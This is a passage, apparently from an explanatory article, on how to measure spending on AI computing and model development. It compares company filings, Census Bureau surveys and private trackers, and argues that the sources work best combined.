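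Share sales have helped, and Denain and Wu call them their best source so far. Listed companies have to keep reporting, which solves much of the continuity problem. But securities law exists to inform investors, who mostly want to know the total cost. Anthropic's figure for computing and infrastructure covers more than serving customers, so it isn't enough on its own to work out what the company spends on new models. A statistical agency can require companies to answer the exact question, including companies that never sell shares.

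Legal powers don't guarantee good data. Only 10 to 15 percent of businesses respond to the Census Bureau's survey, which runs every two weeks, and the bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level results to protect confidentiality, according to Goldschlag. But the results are less than a month old, so official figures can be timely if the questions are short.

Official surveys are also easier for the public to trust, because agencies test their questions and publish their methods. When the Census Bureau reworded its AI question, the change made the reported share of businesses using AI jump from 10 to 17 percent, but anyone could look up the reason. Slok's 65 percent came from an investment firm, and readers have to accept more of it without being able to check.

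Private trackers and compulsory surveys work best together. Trackers can estimate AI computing investment in the current quarter, and a survey can show a year or two later how much too high or too low those estimates were. Trackers could then correct their methods, much as BEA corrects its quarterly estimates when annual data arrive. Even an old figure for the share of computing used to develop models would help, because researchers now have to assume that share.
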